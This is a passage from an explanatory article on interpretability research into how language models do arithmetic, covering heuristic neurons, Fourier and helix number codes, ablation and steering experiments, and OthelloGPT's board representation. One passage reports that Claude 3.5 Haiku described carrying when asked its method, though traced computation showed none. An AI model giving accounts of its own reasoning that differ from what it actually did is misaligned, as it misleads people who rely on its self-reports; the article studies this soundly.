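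The neurons in the example don't distinguish between 158, 168 and 178, the three numbers between 150 and 180 that end in 8. Someone who forgot to borrow would get 168. Subtracting 8 from 6 requires taking ten from the tens column, which changes the answer to 158. Some other neuron or combination of neurons has to promote 158 over 168, and it can do so reliably only if it reflects the borrow. A neuron for "5 in the tens place" would be enough, and the study found neurons of this kind for addition. But that label describes the result of the borrow without explaining how the model computed it.

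Each neuron adds only a little to the logit of 158. According to the researchers, the correct answer gets the highest logit because it fits more of the active heuristics than any other number. The two-rule machine for 47 + 38 works on the same principle, but the model has many more rules, and they overlap.

### Switching heuristics off

If the labels are right, removing all neurons with a given label should mainly reduce the model's accuracy on prompts that fit that label. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set its neurons' activations to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. The model had answered all 200 correctly beforehand.

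| Operator | Average accuracy on prompts that fit the removed heuristic | Average accuracy on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The researchers report that accuracy on prompts that fit the removed heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They think the drop wasn't larger because some neurons don't respond to all the prompts they should, and because several kinds of heuristic support each prompt, so the others can partly make up for a missing one. Both reasons fit the idea of a bag. Accuracy also fell on other prompts, probably in part because the labels overlap. For example, one addition neuron is labeled "240 to 270", "250 to 300" and "5 in the tens place". Removing it as a range neuron also removes whatever it contributes to 152, which has a 5 in the tens place.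 In multiplication, the results for the two kinds of prompt differ by only 9 points, so the labels are a poor guide to which products will be affected.

In the second experiment, the researchers identified all the heuristics that fit a prompt's numbers and correct answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics, up to a fixed number per layer. In all four models, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't fit the prompt. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

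This shows that the labels can predict which neurons a given answer depends on. It is weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the neurons, so many of the neurons they removed push towards that answer. A model that worked out 158 by borrowing would also need neurons that write the result. Some of these might promote "ends in 8" or "150 to 180", and removing them would break the answer just as badly.

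Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to make Llama3-8B give particular wrong answers to addition problems, which is harder than making it fail. They first used patching to find the 320 most important neurons. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while removing 320 random neurons made no difference. They then trained a simple classifier on the 320 activations and used its weights to rank the neurons by importance for each digit of the result.

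To change the model's answer from 136 to 137, the researchers set the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and set the 50 most important for "ends in 7" to their average activation on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of final digits, the final digit changed as intended in 81.4% of cases. The tens digit did so in 68.1% of cases, but the hundreds digit in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. In other Llama models, the success rates for the final digit were lower, at 49.4% and 42.3%. Still, these results show more than the ablations did, because random damage would very rarely produce the intended digit.

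Du and colleagues also tried the original sorting method on their 320 neurons, with labels only for single digits of the result. It labelled just 66 of them, about 20%. This is compatible with the 91%, since their list of labels was much shorter and they had selected fewer neurons. The share of neurons that count as heuristics therefore depends on which heuristics the researchers look for. Their classifier could read the digits from the activations with over 90% accuracy, so the neurons held information about digits that the sorting method mostly missed.

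### When the model gets it wrong

Most of the study uses only prompts that the models answered correctly. This excludes few of Llama3-8B's additions but 16% of its multiplications, and it excludes 96% of Pythia's subtractions. The circuits therefore explain correct answers, which in the weaker models come from an unusual selection of prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had at least as many heuristic neurons that fit them, and apparently slightly more, so a shortage of heuristics does not seem to explain the errors. However, the heuristic neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower for these prompts. A neuron may fit a prompt but respond weakly to it, or its direction may give the correct token little support.

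This explanation is tentative because the difference was small and each group had only 50 prompts. The steering experiments give it some support. Llama3-8B made 388 mistakes in the final digit on the prompts that Du and colleagues used, and strengthening the neurons for the correct digit fixed 213 of them. In those cases, the model had the neurons it needed but didn't activate them correctly.

The comparison doesn't show what kind of mistakes the model made. If Llama3-8B often answered 168 for 226 − 68, that would suggest a weakness in borrowing. Answers such as 157 or 159 would suggest that it can estimate the size of the answer but can't reliably get the final digits right. A total for the correct token can't distinguish these cases, because it leaves out the support for the token the model chose instead. A noisy version of an algorithm would also fail occasionally, although Nikankin and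 colleagues contrast the model's failures with the robustness of a true algorithm.

### Heuristics during training

A model might learn an algorithm early in training and replace it with heuristics later, or the other way round. Nikankin and colleagues could check this in Pythia because its developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training. They compared the final version, at step 143,000, with earlier ones at intervals of 10,000 steps, back to step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered its arithmetic good enough to study.

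The heuristics built up gradually during training. At each stage, some neurons already had their final label, and the share that did grew steadily. On average, these neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at the earlier stages, so the heuristics that later disappeared had never contributed much. Removing the neurons whose heuristics fit a prompt hurt performance at every stage. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely to have existed at any point.

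This is reasonable for Pythia, but even the finished model gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so the result doesn't show how a model that is good at arithmetic learns it. Gradual growth also doesn't rule out an algorithm, since the rotation procedure that Nanda and colleagues found developed gradually too. A similar study of Llama3-70B would be more informative, but it would need copies of that model from earlier in training.

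### Neither memorisation nor an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Belinkov (2025), a co-author of the study, was more cautious in his talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*. He called the bag of heuristics a hypothesis, described it as "kind of in between" memorisation and generalisation, and suggested it might apply to language models more broadly.

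If memorisation means storing each sum separately, the case against it is good. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 covers 4,216 subtractions, and 3,200 neurons are too few for each subtraction to have its own. But the researchers also speak of "memorized rules", and some neurons fit that phrase well, such as the one for 1, 2, 7 and 8. The study also didn't separate sums that were in the models' training data from sums that weren't. Numbers up to 300 are common in text, so correct answers in this range are weak evidence of generalisation.

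The case against an algorithm is less complete. Many of the labels refer to the result, as in "result ends in 8". A neuron can respond to this property only if earlier parts of the model, or the neuron's own input weights, have already combined the final digits of 226 and 68, and the label doesn't describe how. The indirect heuristics raise a related problem. If neurons in layer 17 prepare information that neurons in layer 24 use, part of the process has an order, and the ablations don't test how much depends on that order. The researchers accept that language models use Fourier features for addition but regard them as one part of a broader mechanism.

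Heuristics could also be parts of something more organised. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama3-8B that were sensitive to only one digit position, and grouped them by position. In their example, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578, and they replace the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the final digit changes, giving 573. The group for a position often includes neurons whose heuristics concern that position. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group, and one for even results belongs to the units group.

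Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of circuits that work digit by digit. Their comparison was small and relied on inspecting maps of individual neurons, and they present it as preliminary. If they are right, a neuron that seems to detect results between 900 and 999 is detecting a hundreds digit of 9, which looks like a range when the results are plotted as whole numbers. This explanation works less well for the neuron that responds to multiples of 13, because no single digit determines whether a number is a multiple of 13.

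The way models split numbers into tokens further limits the conclusion. All four models in the original study read and write most of the relevant numbers as single tokens, so they have to produce all of a result such as 158 in one forward pass. A model with one token per digit has to produce only the 1 first. Baeumel and colleagues examined such a model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, on sums with three-digit results. While it was preparing the hundreds digit, between 70% and 90% of the neurons in each later MLP layer were sensitive to the hundreds. A smaller group sensitive to the tens appeared briefly and then shrank, and the researchers found no group sensitive to the units.

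They think the tens group may check whether a carry will affect the first digit. A model of this kind can leave the remaining digits for later passes, as people do when they write out a sum, although it starts with the first digit and people start with the last. The bag of heuristics may therefore arise partly from having to give a three-digit answer all at once.

### The same sums in words and code

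A general procedure for subtraction should work the same way whether the problem is "226 − 68 =", a story about someone who spends 68 of their 226 dollars, or a line of Python code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, from July 2026, tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. The models' accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words. The smallest model, with about a billion weights, got 21%, 73% and 48% respectively.

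The researchers searched for the most important neurons in each format separately, then looked for neurons that appeared on all three lists. The lists overlapped most, relative to their length, when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. In addition and subtraction, the shared neurons alone gave nearly full faithfulness when they came from lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons reduced faithfulness quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In all these tests, the researchers left the attention heads and the first half of the model intact.

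One experiment used arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another. The researchers copied the activations of shared neurons, taken from the top 50 or so in each layer, from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction when the failed problem was in symbols. It repaired 80% to 85% of failures in multiplication. In division, it repaired about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but was less consistent when they came from code. Copying activations from random neurons repaired almost none of the failures.

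*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* concludes that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format. The evidence supports this for the last stage of the computation. But by then, the neurons in the successful run already carry information about the correct answer, so copying their activations into the failed run largely supplies that answer. The original mistake could have arisen earlier, such as when the model read the problem or moved the two numbers to the final position.

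The result rules out one version of the bag of heuristics, in which the rules depend on the exact form "226 − 68 =". Reuse across formats is one sign of an algorithm, but heuristics can also be reused. Once attention has copied the same two numbers and operator to the last position, a rule such as "result ends in 8" can apply in any format. Finding that the model uses the same neurons within a longer calculation would be stronger evidence of a general procedure.

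The study also checked whether the shared neurons kept their labels across formats. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% had exactly the same types of label in all three formats, ranging from 20% in multiplication to 54% in addition. Partial agreement was much higher. For any two formats, an average of 75% of the label types that a neuron had in either format appeared in both. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since shuffling the labels among the neurons in multiplication still gave 57%, compared with the actual 76%. The program labelled all 733 shared neurons in multiplication but only 424 of the 768 in division. The labels may well vary more than the neurons do, because a neuron that scores slightly above the 60% threshold in symbols and slightly below it in code loses its label even if it does almost the same thing in both.

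## Do other studies of the same sums find an algorithm?

Other researchers studying addition in pretrained language models have found more order than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In most of their accounts, the models represent numbers as positions on circles, as the small networks that add modulo 113 do, even though ordinary sums don't wrap around.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then converted the output of each layer directly into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, some layers gave higher scores to all numbers near 108, which is a wave with a long period. Others gave higher scores to numbers at regular intervals,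 such as every even number, which is a wave with period 2. The most prominent short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Filtering out the long waves from the MLP layers reduced accuracy to 36%. The wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the correct final digit. Filtering out the short waves from the attention layers reduced accuracy to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. The long waves therefore determine the answer's approximate size, and the short waves determine its final digit.

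The extra training on sums could have created this mechanism, but two findings suggest that it begins to form during training on ordinary text. GPT-J and another model, Phi-2, showed similar waves without the extra training, and 93% and 73% of their errors, respectively, were multiples of 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on the sums from scratch, it got only 54% of the sums right, but it got 100% right when they gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text.

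### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a complete procedure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction before each sum. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They propose that each model represents a number *a* as

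helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The nine values in brackets are the number itself and its two coordinates on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* converts them into the model's activations. The number 47, for example, is seven tenths of the way around the circle of period 10 and almost halfway around the circle of period 100. With only one circle, the numbers would form a spring, because each successive number is further along a line and further around the circle.

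To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation of the first number in GPT-J. Inserting the real activation of the correct number raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 8.3, and inserting the value computed from the helix raised it by 7.2. A general-purpose statistical summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which matters because a flexible enough formula can fit almost any data.

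In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the answer tokens.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say this is the same as the clock procedure of Nanda and colleagues. The best evidence comes from the last position, where a nine-parameter helix for *a* + *b* worked better at some layers than a 27-dimensional statistical summary.

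The study doesn't explain how the third step works. The researchers suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. This matters because the pizza procedure also ends with the cosine and sine of *a* + *b*, so a good fit for the sum doesn't show which procedure the MLPs use to produce it. The researchers also fitted waves to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. These fits preserved roughly 75% of the performance that the neurons' real values gave, which is good evidence about what information the neurons get from the helices. In Llama3.1-8B the helix for the sum had less influence, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that model probably uses a modified algorithm.

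They also considered why a model would use circles when it could add along a line. GPT-J's representations of numbers lie close to a line, with an *R*² of 0.997. But when they added numbers using positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%. Small deviations from the line are enough to change a sum to the next number. On a circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are much further apart relative to the whole circle, so the same deviations are less likely to change the answer.

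GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. The low answers were no more common on sums that need a carry, so forgotten carries don't seem to explain them. The researchers therefore attribute the errors to the last step, in which answers 10 apart get similar scores.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, computes 36 + 59. To see which features activated which others on a given prompt, they trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They could then check the result by altering those features in the original model.

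They found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 contributes to a lookup-like feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

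This is similar to the two-rule machine for 47 + 38, but an estimate centred on 92 avoids the errors caused by fixed bands of ten. The nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. As long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the correct final digit is the right answer. For 42 + 38, an estimate of 79 and a final digit of 0 give 80, where the fixed bands gave 70. If each number is known to within 2, the estimate is off by at most 4, which is close enough.

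Each path is a heuristic, since neither determines the answer alone. Together they form a short, exact procedure for adding two numbers: estimate the sum to within 5, look up the final digit, and take the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. This procedure involves no carrying, although Claude described carrying when the researchers asked for its method. It also fits GPT-J's errors, because an estimate that is off by a little more than 5 makes the answer off by exactly 10, whether or not the sum needs a carry.

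The lookup-like feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 to 39 minutes began at minute 6 and would end at minute 45, and another was a table of costs that rose by a fixed amount each month. A third was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume's year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

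The researchers also traced (4 + 5) × 3, where the sum is only an intermediate step. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but other features detected the multiplication that followed and used the 9 to produce 27. A general procedure should allow the same component to be used inside a longer calculation, although the researchers call this trace only suggestive. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. The traces therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add in this way, but not how often it does.

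### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the components it also uses for "6+8=", and later converts 14 to February. The model represents the months as points on a circle, in calendar order, but it doesn't find the answer by rotating six steps around this circle, as the small networks that add modulo 12 or 113 would.

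The model's accuracy already suggested this. The model was always right when the answer fell within the same calendar year, but only 55% of the time when the count passed December, even though the step from December to January is like any other on a circle.

The researchers tried to find where the model adds by looking for small sets of directions in the residual stream that each carry a single quantity. Suppose one prompt asks for six months after October and another for two months after April. If a set of directions carries the starting month, copying the activations along those directions from the first prompt into the second should change the second answer to December, two months after October. The researchers trained the directions so that such swaps gave the expected answer, then tested them on new pairs of prompts.

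Just before the MLP in layer 18, the starting month and the number of months to add had separate directions, and swapping either one worked in over 90% of cases. Immediately after this MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, and other directions carried the answer. The same happened with weekdays and with hours on a 24-hour clock. In plain addition, the answer also appeared after this MLP, but swapping the individual numbers before it worked only a little over 60% of the time. The researchers found no circle of months at the last position in layer 18. One appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

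They then patched activations between different kinds of problem. Putting activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February, and putting activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14. The second experiment also distinguished sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. It worked in more than 60% of cases, counting those in which the model answered 114 instead of 14.

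The patching also recovered correct sums from questions that the model got wrong. For example, the model gave the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. The correct sum is 10 + 20 = 30, which corresponds to June, and the model's activations from this question produced 30 when patched into an addition problem. Across all the months questions the model got wrong, patching produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to come from converting the sum to a month.

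In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer, that write mainly in the directions that carry the answer in plain addition. Of these, 16 also write mainly in the answer's directions for problems about months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. The researchers measured accuracy after setting these neurons to zero, and again after zeroing all the others in the layer instead.

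| Task | Unmodified model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The other 31 layers stayed intact throughout, so these neurons don't add by themselves. Earlier layers bring them the two numbers, and later layers turn their output into a token. But the results show that one very small group of neurons performs the same step in four kinds of problem.

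The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, the neurons in each group become active at intervals of that group's period, and they write to a circle with the same period. For example, the sum for "four hours after 18:00" is 22, which is two fifths of a turn around the circle of period 5. Each neuron in the period-5 group contributes an arrow whose length depends on its activation, and the arrows add up to one that points roughly to that position. The other groups do the same on their own circles, and no single neuron represents 22.

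The group with period 2 has just two neurons, which separate odd sums from even ones. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The longer periods seem to give an approximate answer, which the short ones make more precise.

These neurons may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. In one neuron, for example, one reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Their product combines the two numbers, as the clock procedure requires, but the neuron also resembles an entry in a table of remainders. The explanation is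 less clear for plain addition, where both readings in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers.

These results come from a single model, and some parts of the mechanism are still missing. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the additional errors were in sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. They could also steer the model towards a chosen month by moving its activations along the circles they had found for addition, but only after making the circles ten times larger, and this still failed on some prompts. They didn't study how the model converts 14 to February. The weekdays are especially puzzling, because the model's sums came out 4 higher than expected, as though Monday were day 5.

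### Separate digits and numbers held in reserve

A circle of period 10 gives the final digit, but no circle gives the tens digit alone, so the circles don't correspond exactly to decimal digits. Yet Baeumel and colleagues could change single digits of an answer, such as turning 578 into 573. This worked in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which represent three-digit numbers as single tokens, and in Gemma 2, which doesn't.

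They had chosen the neurons for each digit position by how well their activations distinguished the single-digit sums there, such as 7 + 1 in the units. The results below show the share of additions in which replacing these activations changed the intended digit but not the other two.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 34% |
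| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 52% |

When the intervention failed, the model usually kept its original answer or changed other digits as well. The tens digit was the hardest to change in both Llama models, as expected if they had no circle specifically for it, but it was the easiest to change in OLMo.

These experiments used only problems without carries, in which the digits of the answer don't depend on one another. They show that the model's components can be separated by digit, which is harder to explain if every heuristic responds to the number as a whole. They are weaker evidence about whether the model has a procedure for carrying, though Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. The groups are also large enough to be compatible with many procedures. About 60% of the neurons in each of Llama 3 8B's MLP layers belonged to at least one group.

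*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer Google model, Gemma 4 12B, on additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, presented either as text or as pictures of the same text. For each combination of operation and format, the study found 22 directions in layer 43 of 48 that carried the result. Using the text directions on pictures of the same operation recovered only 53% of the effect that the pictures' own directions had. After one rotation and a change of scale, the figure rose to 91%. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same pattern for text and pictures, but orients the pattern differently.

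Gemma 4 writes its answers one digit at a time. Nine of the 22 directions control the digit it is about to write. The other 13 have little effect on that digit but still encode the whole number. The researchers combined the nine directions from a problem with the answer 52 with the other 13 from a problem with the answer 57. The model still wrote 5 first. Across many such pairs, its preferred next digit matched the number in the 13 directions 78% of the time.

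Gemma 4 has the second digit ready before it writes the first, at least for two-digit results. The findings on Gemma 2 had suggested that a model with one token per digit might leave the later digits for later passes. Juan and colleagues found the same division of labour as in Gemma 4 in Ministral-3-14B, a model from the French company Mistral. But the pattern also appeared when Gemma 4 only had to repeat a number. It is a way of holding a number, however the model arrived at that number, so it doesn't show how the model adds.

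### Heuristics as parts of a Fourier code

Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found can be parts of a code made of waves. For example, neuron 4942 is active in bands that repeat every 50 numbers, like the high parts of a wave with period 50. The heuristic "the result is even" fits a wave with period 2, since it holds for every second number.

Picking out results that end in 8 takes several waves. A wave of period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 8 gives them a score of 1, but those ending in 7 or 9 still get 0.81. A wave of period 2 adds 1 for even numbers and subtracts 1 for odd ones. A wave of period 5 adds 1 for numbers ending in 8 or 3, and 0.31 for those ending in 7 or 9. When the three are added, numbers ending in 8 score 3, and no other final digit scores more than 0.5. A later neuron that reads all three waves can therefore respond to results ending in 8 almost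 as sharply as if the model had stored the rule "the result ends in 8".

A heuristic that detects a range of results can be the coarse part of the same code. Results between 150 and 180 lie on one stretch of the helix's line, or near the top of a very long wave. Circles with periods up to 100 can't identify such a range alone, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles that Feucht and colleagues found. This overlap would also explain the 114 in their patching experiments.

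The code may explain how the model prefers 158 to 168 for 226 − 68 without working out the borrow, which the heuristics left unexplained. On a circle of period 20, 226 is at position 6 and 68 is at position 8. Going back 8 from 6 leads to position 18, where 158 is, while 168 is on the opposite side, at position 8. Subtracting by rotation therefore separates the two candidates without borrowing. Feucht and colleagues tested only addition, so whether Llama subtracts this way is still a conjecture.

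The two accounts may also describe different stages of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues took their examples of neurons that favour particular answers from layers 24 and 30. If the MLP in layer 18 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B combines the numbers, these neurons could be translating a finished sum into tokens, like the later MLPs in GPT-J. Heuristics such as "ends in 8" and "between 150 and 180" would then describe how the model produces its output, and the addition would be a compact earlier step that several kinds of problem share. This seems the most plausible way to combine the findings on addition in Llama. A direct test would be to rotate one of the circles in layer 18 and check whether the later heuristic neurons' activations change accordingly.

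### Where the accounts don't fit together

The reconciliation works best for addition. Nikankin and colleagues also studied multiplication and division, where they found a neuron for multiples of 13 and one that favours 1, 2, 7 and 8. Neither matches any period reported in the other studies. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix did worse than a general statistical summary when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a very simple equation. They conclude that numbers probably have further structure that the helix leaves out.

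Addition and subtraction may not share one mechanism either. Only 9% to 20% of the 100 neurons that Baeumel and colleagues ranked highest for each digit position were the same for both operations. Yet in Gemma 4, the directions that represented the result for one operation worked fairly well for the other, recovering 77% of the effect when the format stayed the same. Models may represent the result similarly for both operations but use different neurons to compute it.

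The number ranges differ too. Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 99 partly because GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, where GPT-J got 23% of additions right, compared with 80.5% on numbers up to 99 with an added instruction. A model could have a fairly clean procedure for two-digit numbers and rely on looser rules for larger ones. The methods also select different neurons. The 28 neurons come from a single layer and were chosen because they write in the directions that carry the sum, while Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. A search for one compact step will tend to miss the many smaller contributions around it.

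The results differ most clearly between models. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions that carry the result by how closely they matched the Fourier waves. In Llama3.1-8B, the 11 closest recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4, the 11 closest recovered about 23%, the other 11 recovered 7%, and only the two sets together produced the full effect. Moving activations along the circles made the intended number the top answer in 52% of attempts in Llama, but in only about 5% in Gemma 4, close to chance. Gemma 4's activations also form visible circles, so such circles are weak evidence that a model's answers depend on them.

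## Are mechanisms outside arithmetic more principled?

Some mechanisms outside arithmetic are more principled. Researchers have found circuits in language models that work the same way whatever a text is about, and others that add up loose associations, much as the heuristics for arithmetic do. OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, is the most closely studied case outside arithmetic and contains both kinds of mechanism.

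### A board that the model never saw

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every enclosed disc then flips to the other colour. One move can therefore flip discs far from where the new disc lands, and the same disc can flip many times in a game.

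In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, with one token per square, and no information that C4 is next to B4 or that a board exists. Its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. They also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This version made illegal moves in 0.02% of cases. None of the test sequences were in its training data, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

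The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A small neural network was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but a linear probe, which can only detect fixed directions, was wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained with the wrong labels. OthelloGPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), so the labels swap after every move. With these labels, linear probes were wrong only 0.4% of the time.

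A probe could score fairly well even if the model didn't track colour changes, because a disc often keeps the colour it started with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probe with a baseline that records who played on each square and when, but ignores flips. The baseline scored 0.803 and the probe scored 0.986.

To find out whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Measured against the altered board, the original predictions had an average of 2.68 errors, and the predictions after the change had 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.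 Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the residual stream. OthelloGPT therefore has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the situation that determines its output.

### How the model fills in the board

A person would track the board by applying each move to the previous position. OthelloGPT can't do this for a whole game, which may have 60 moves, because it has only eight layers. Each layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier moves, so the early layers at the next move can't use a board that the model finishes computing in layer 6.

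Empty squares are easy to identify because discs never leave the board. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes attention heads in the first layer that pass each played move on to later positions. Right after this step, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The rule is compact, exact and the same for every square.

Colours are harder. The 2024 report that OthelloGPT had learned a bag of heuristics concluded that the model computes colours with many local rules, and *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of these rules in detail. The rule concerns A4, on the edge of the board, and the next three squares in the same column, B4, C4 and D4. Suppose a player who holds D4 places a disc on A4 while the opponent holds B4 and C4. The discs on B4 and C4 change colour, so the whole line now belongs to that player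 and is "theirs" from the next player's point of view.

The model's rule is cruder. If someone has just played A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It doesn't need to check that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. The steps are:

1. A neuron in the first layer responds to the move A4.
2. Another neuron in the same layer responds if A4 comes before B4 in the list of moves, which means that B4 is still empty. Three attention heads supply the information about B4.
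3. A neuron in the second layer receives a positive signal from the A4 neuron and a stronger negative one from the neuron that detects an empty B4. If it becomes active, it writes "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4.

In a set of 50 games, the neuron in the second layer was active every time a player chose A4, except in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, presumably because the model has not yet computed them by the second layer. In seven games, at least one of the two squares should have been "mine", and the neuron pushed it the wrong way. Later layers corrected the mistake each time. In one game, C4 read as "theirs" after the second layer, was undecided after the third and read as "mine" after the fourth.

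This rule is a heuristic in the narrow sense, and only a small part of the whole. Where the researcher first noticed it, it explained only 20% to 25% of the shift of C4 towards "theirs", and at least two other neurons pushed the same squares in the same direction.

### From the board to legal moves

Once the model has represented the board, it still has to find the legal moves. The 2024 report counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters of them almost without error.

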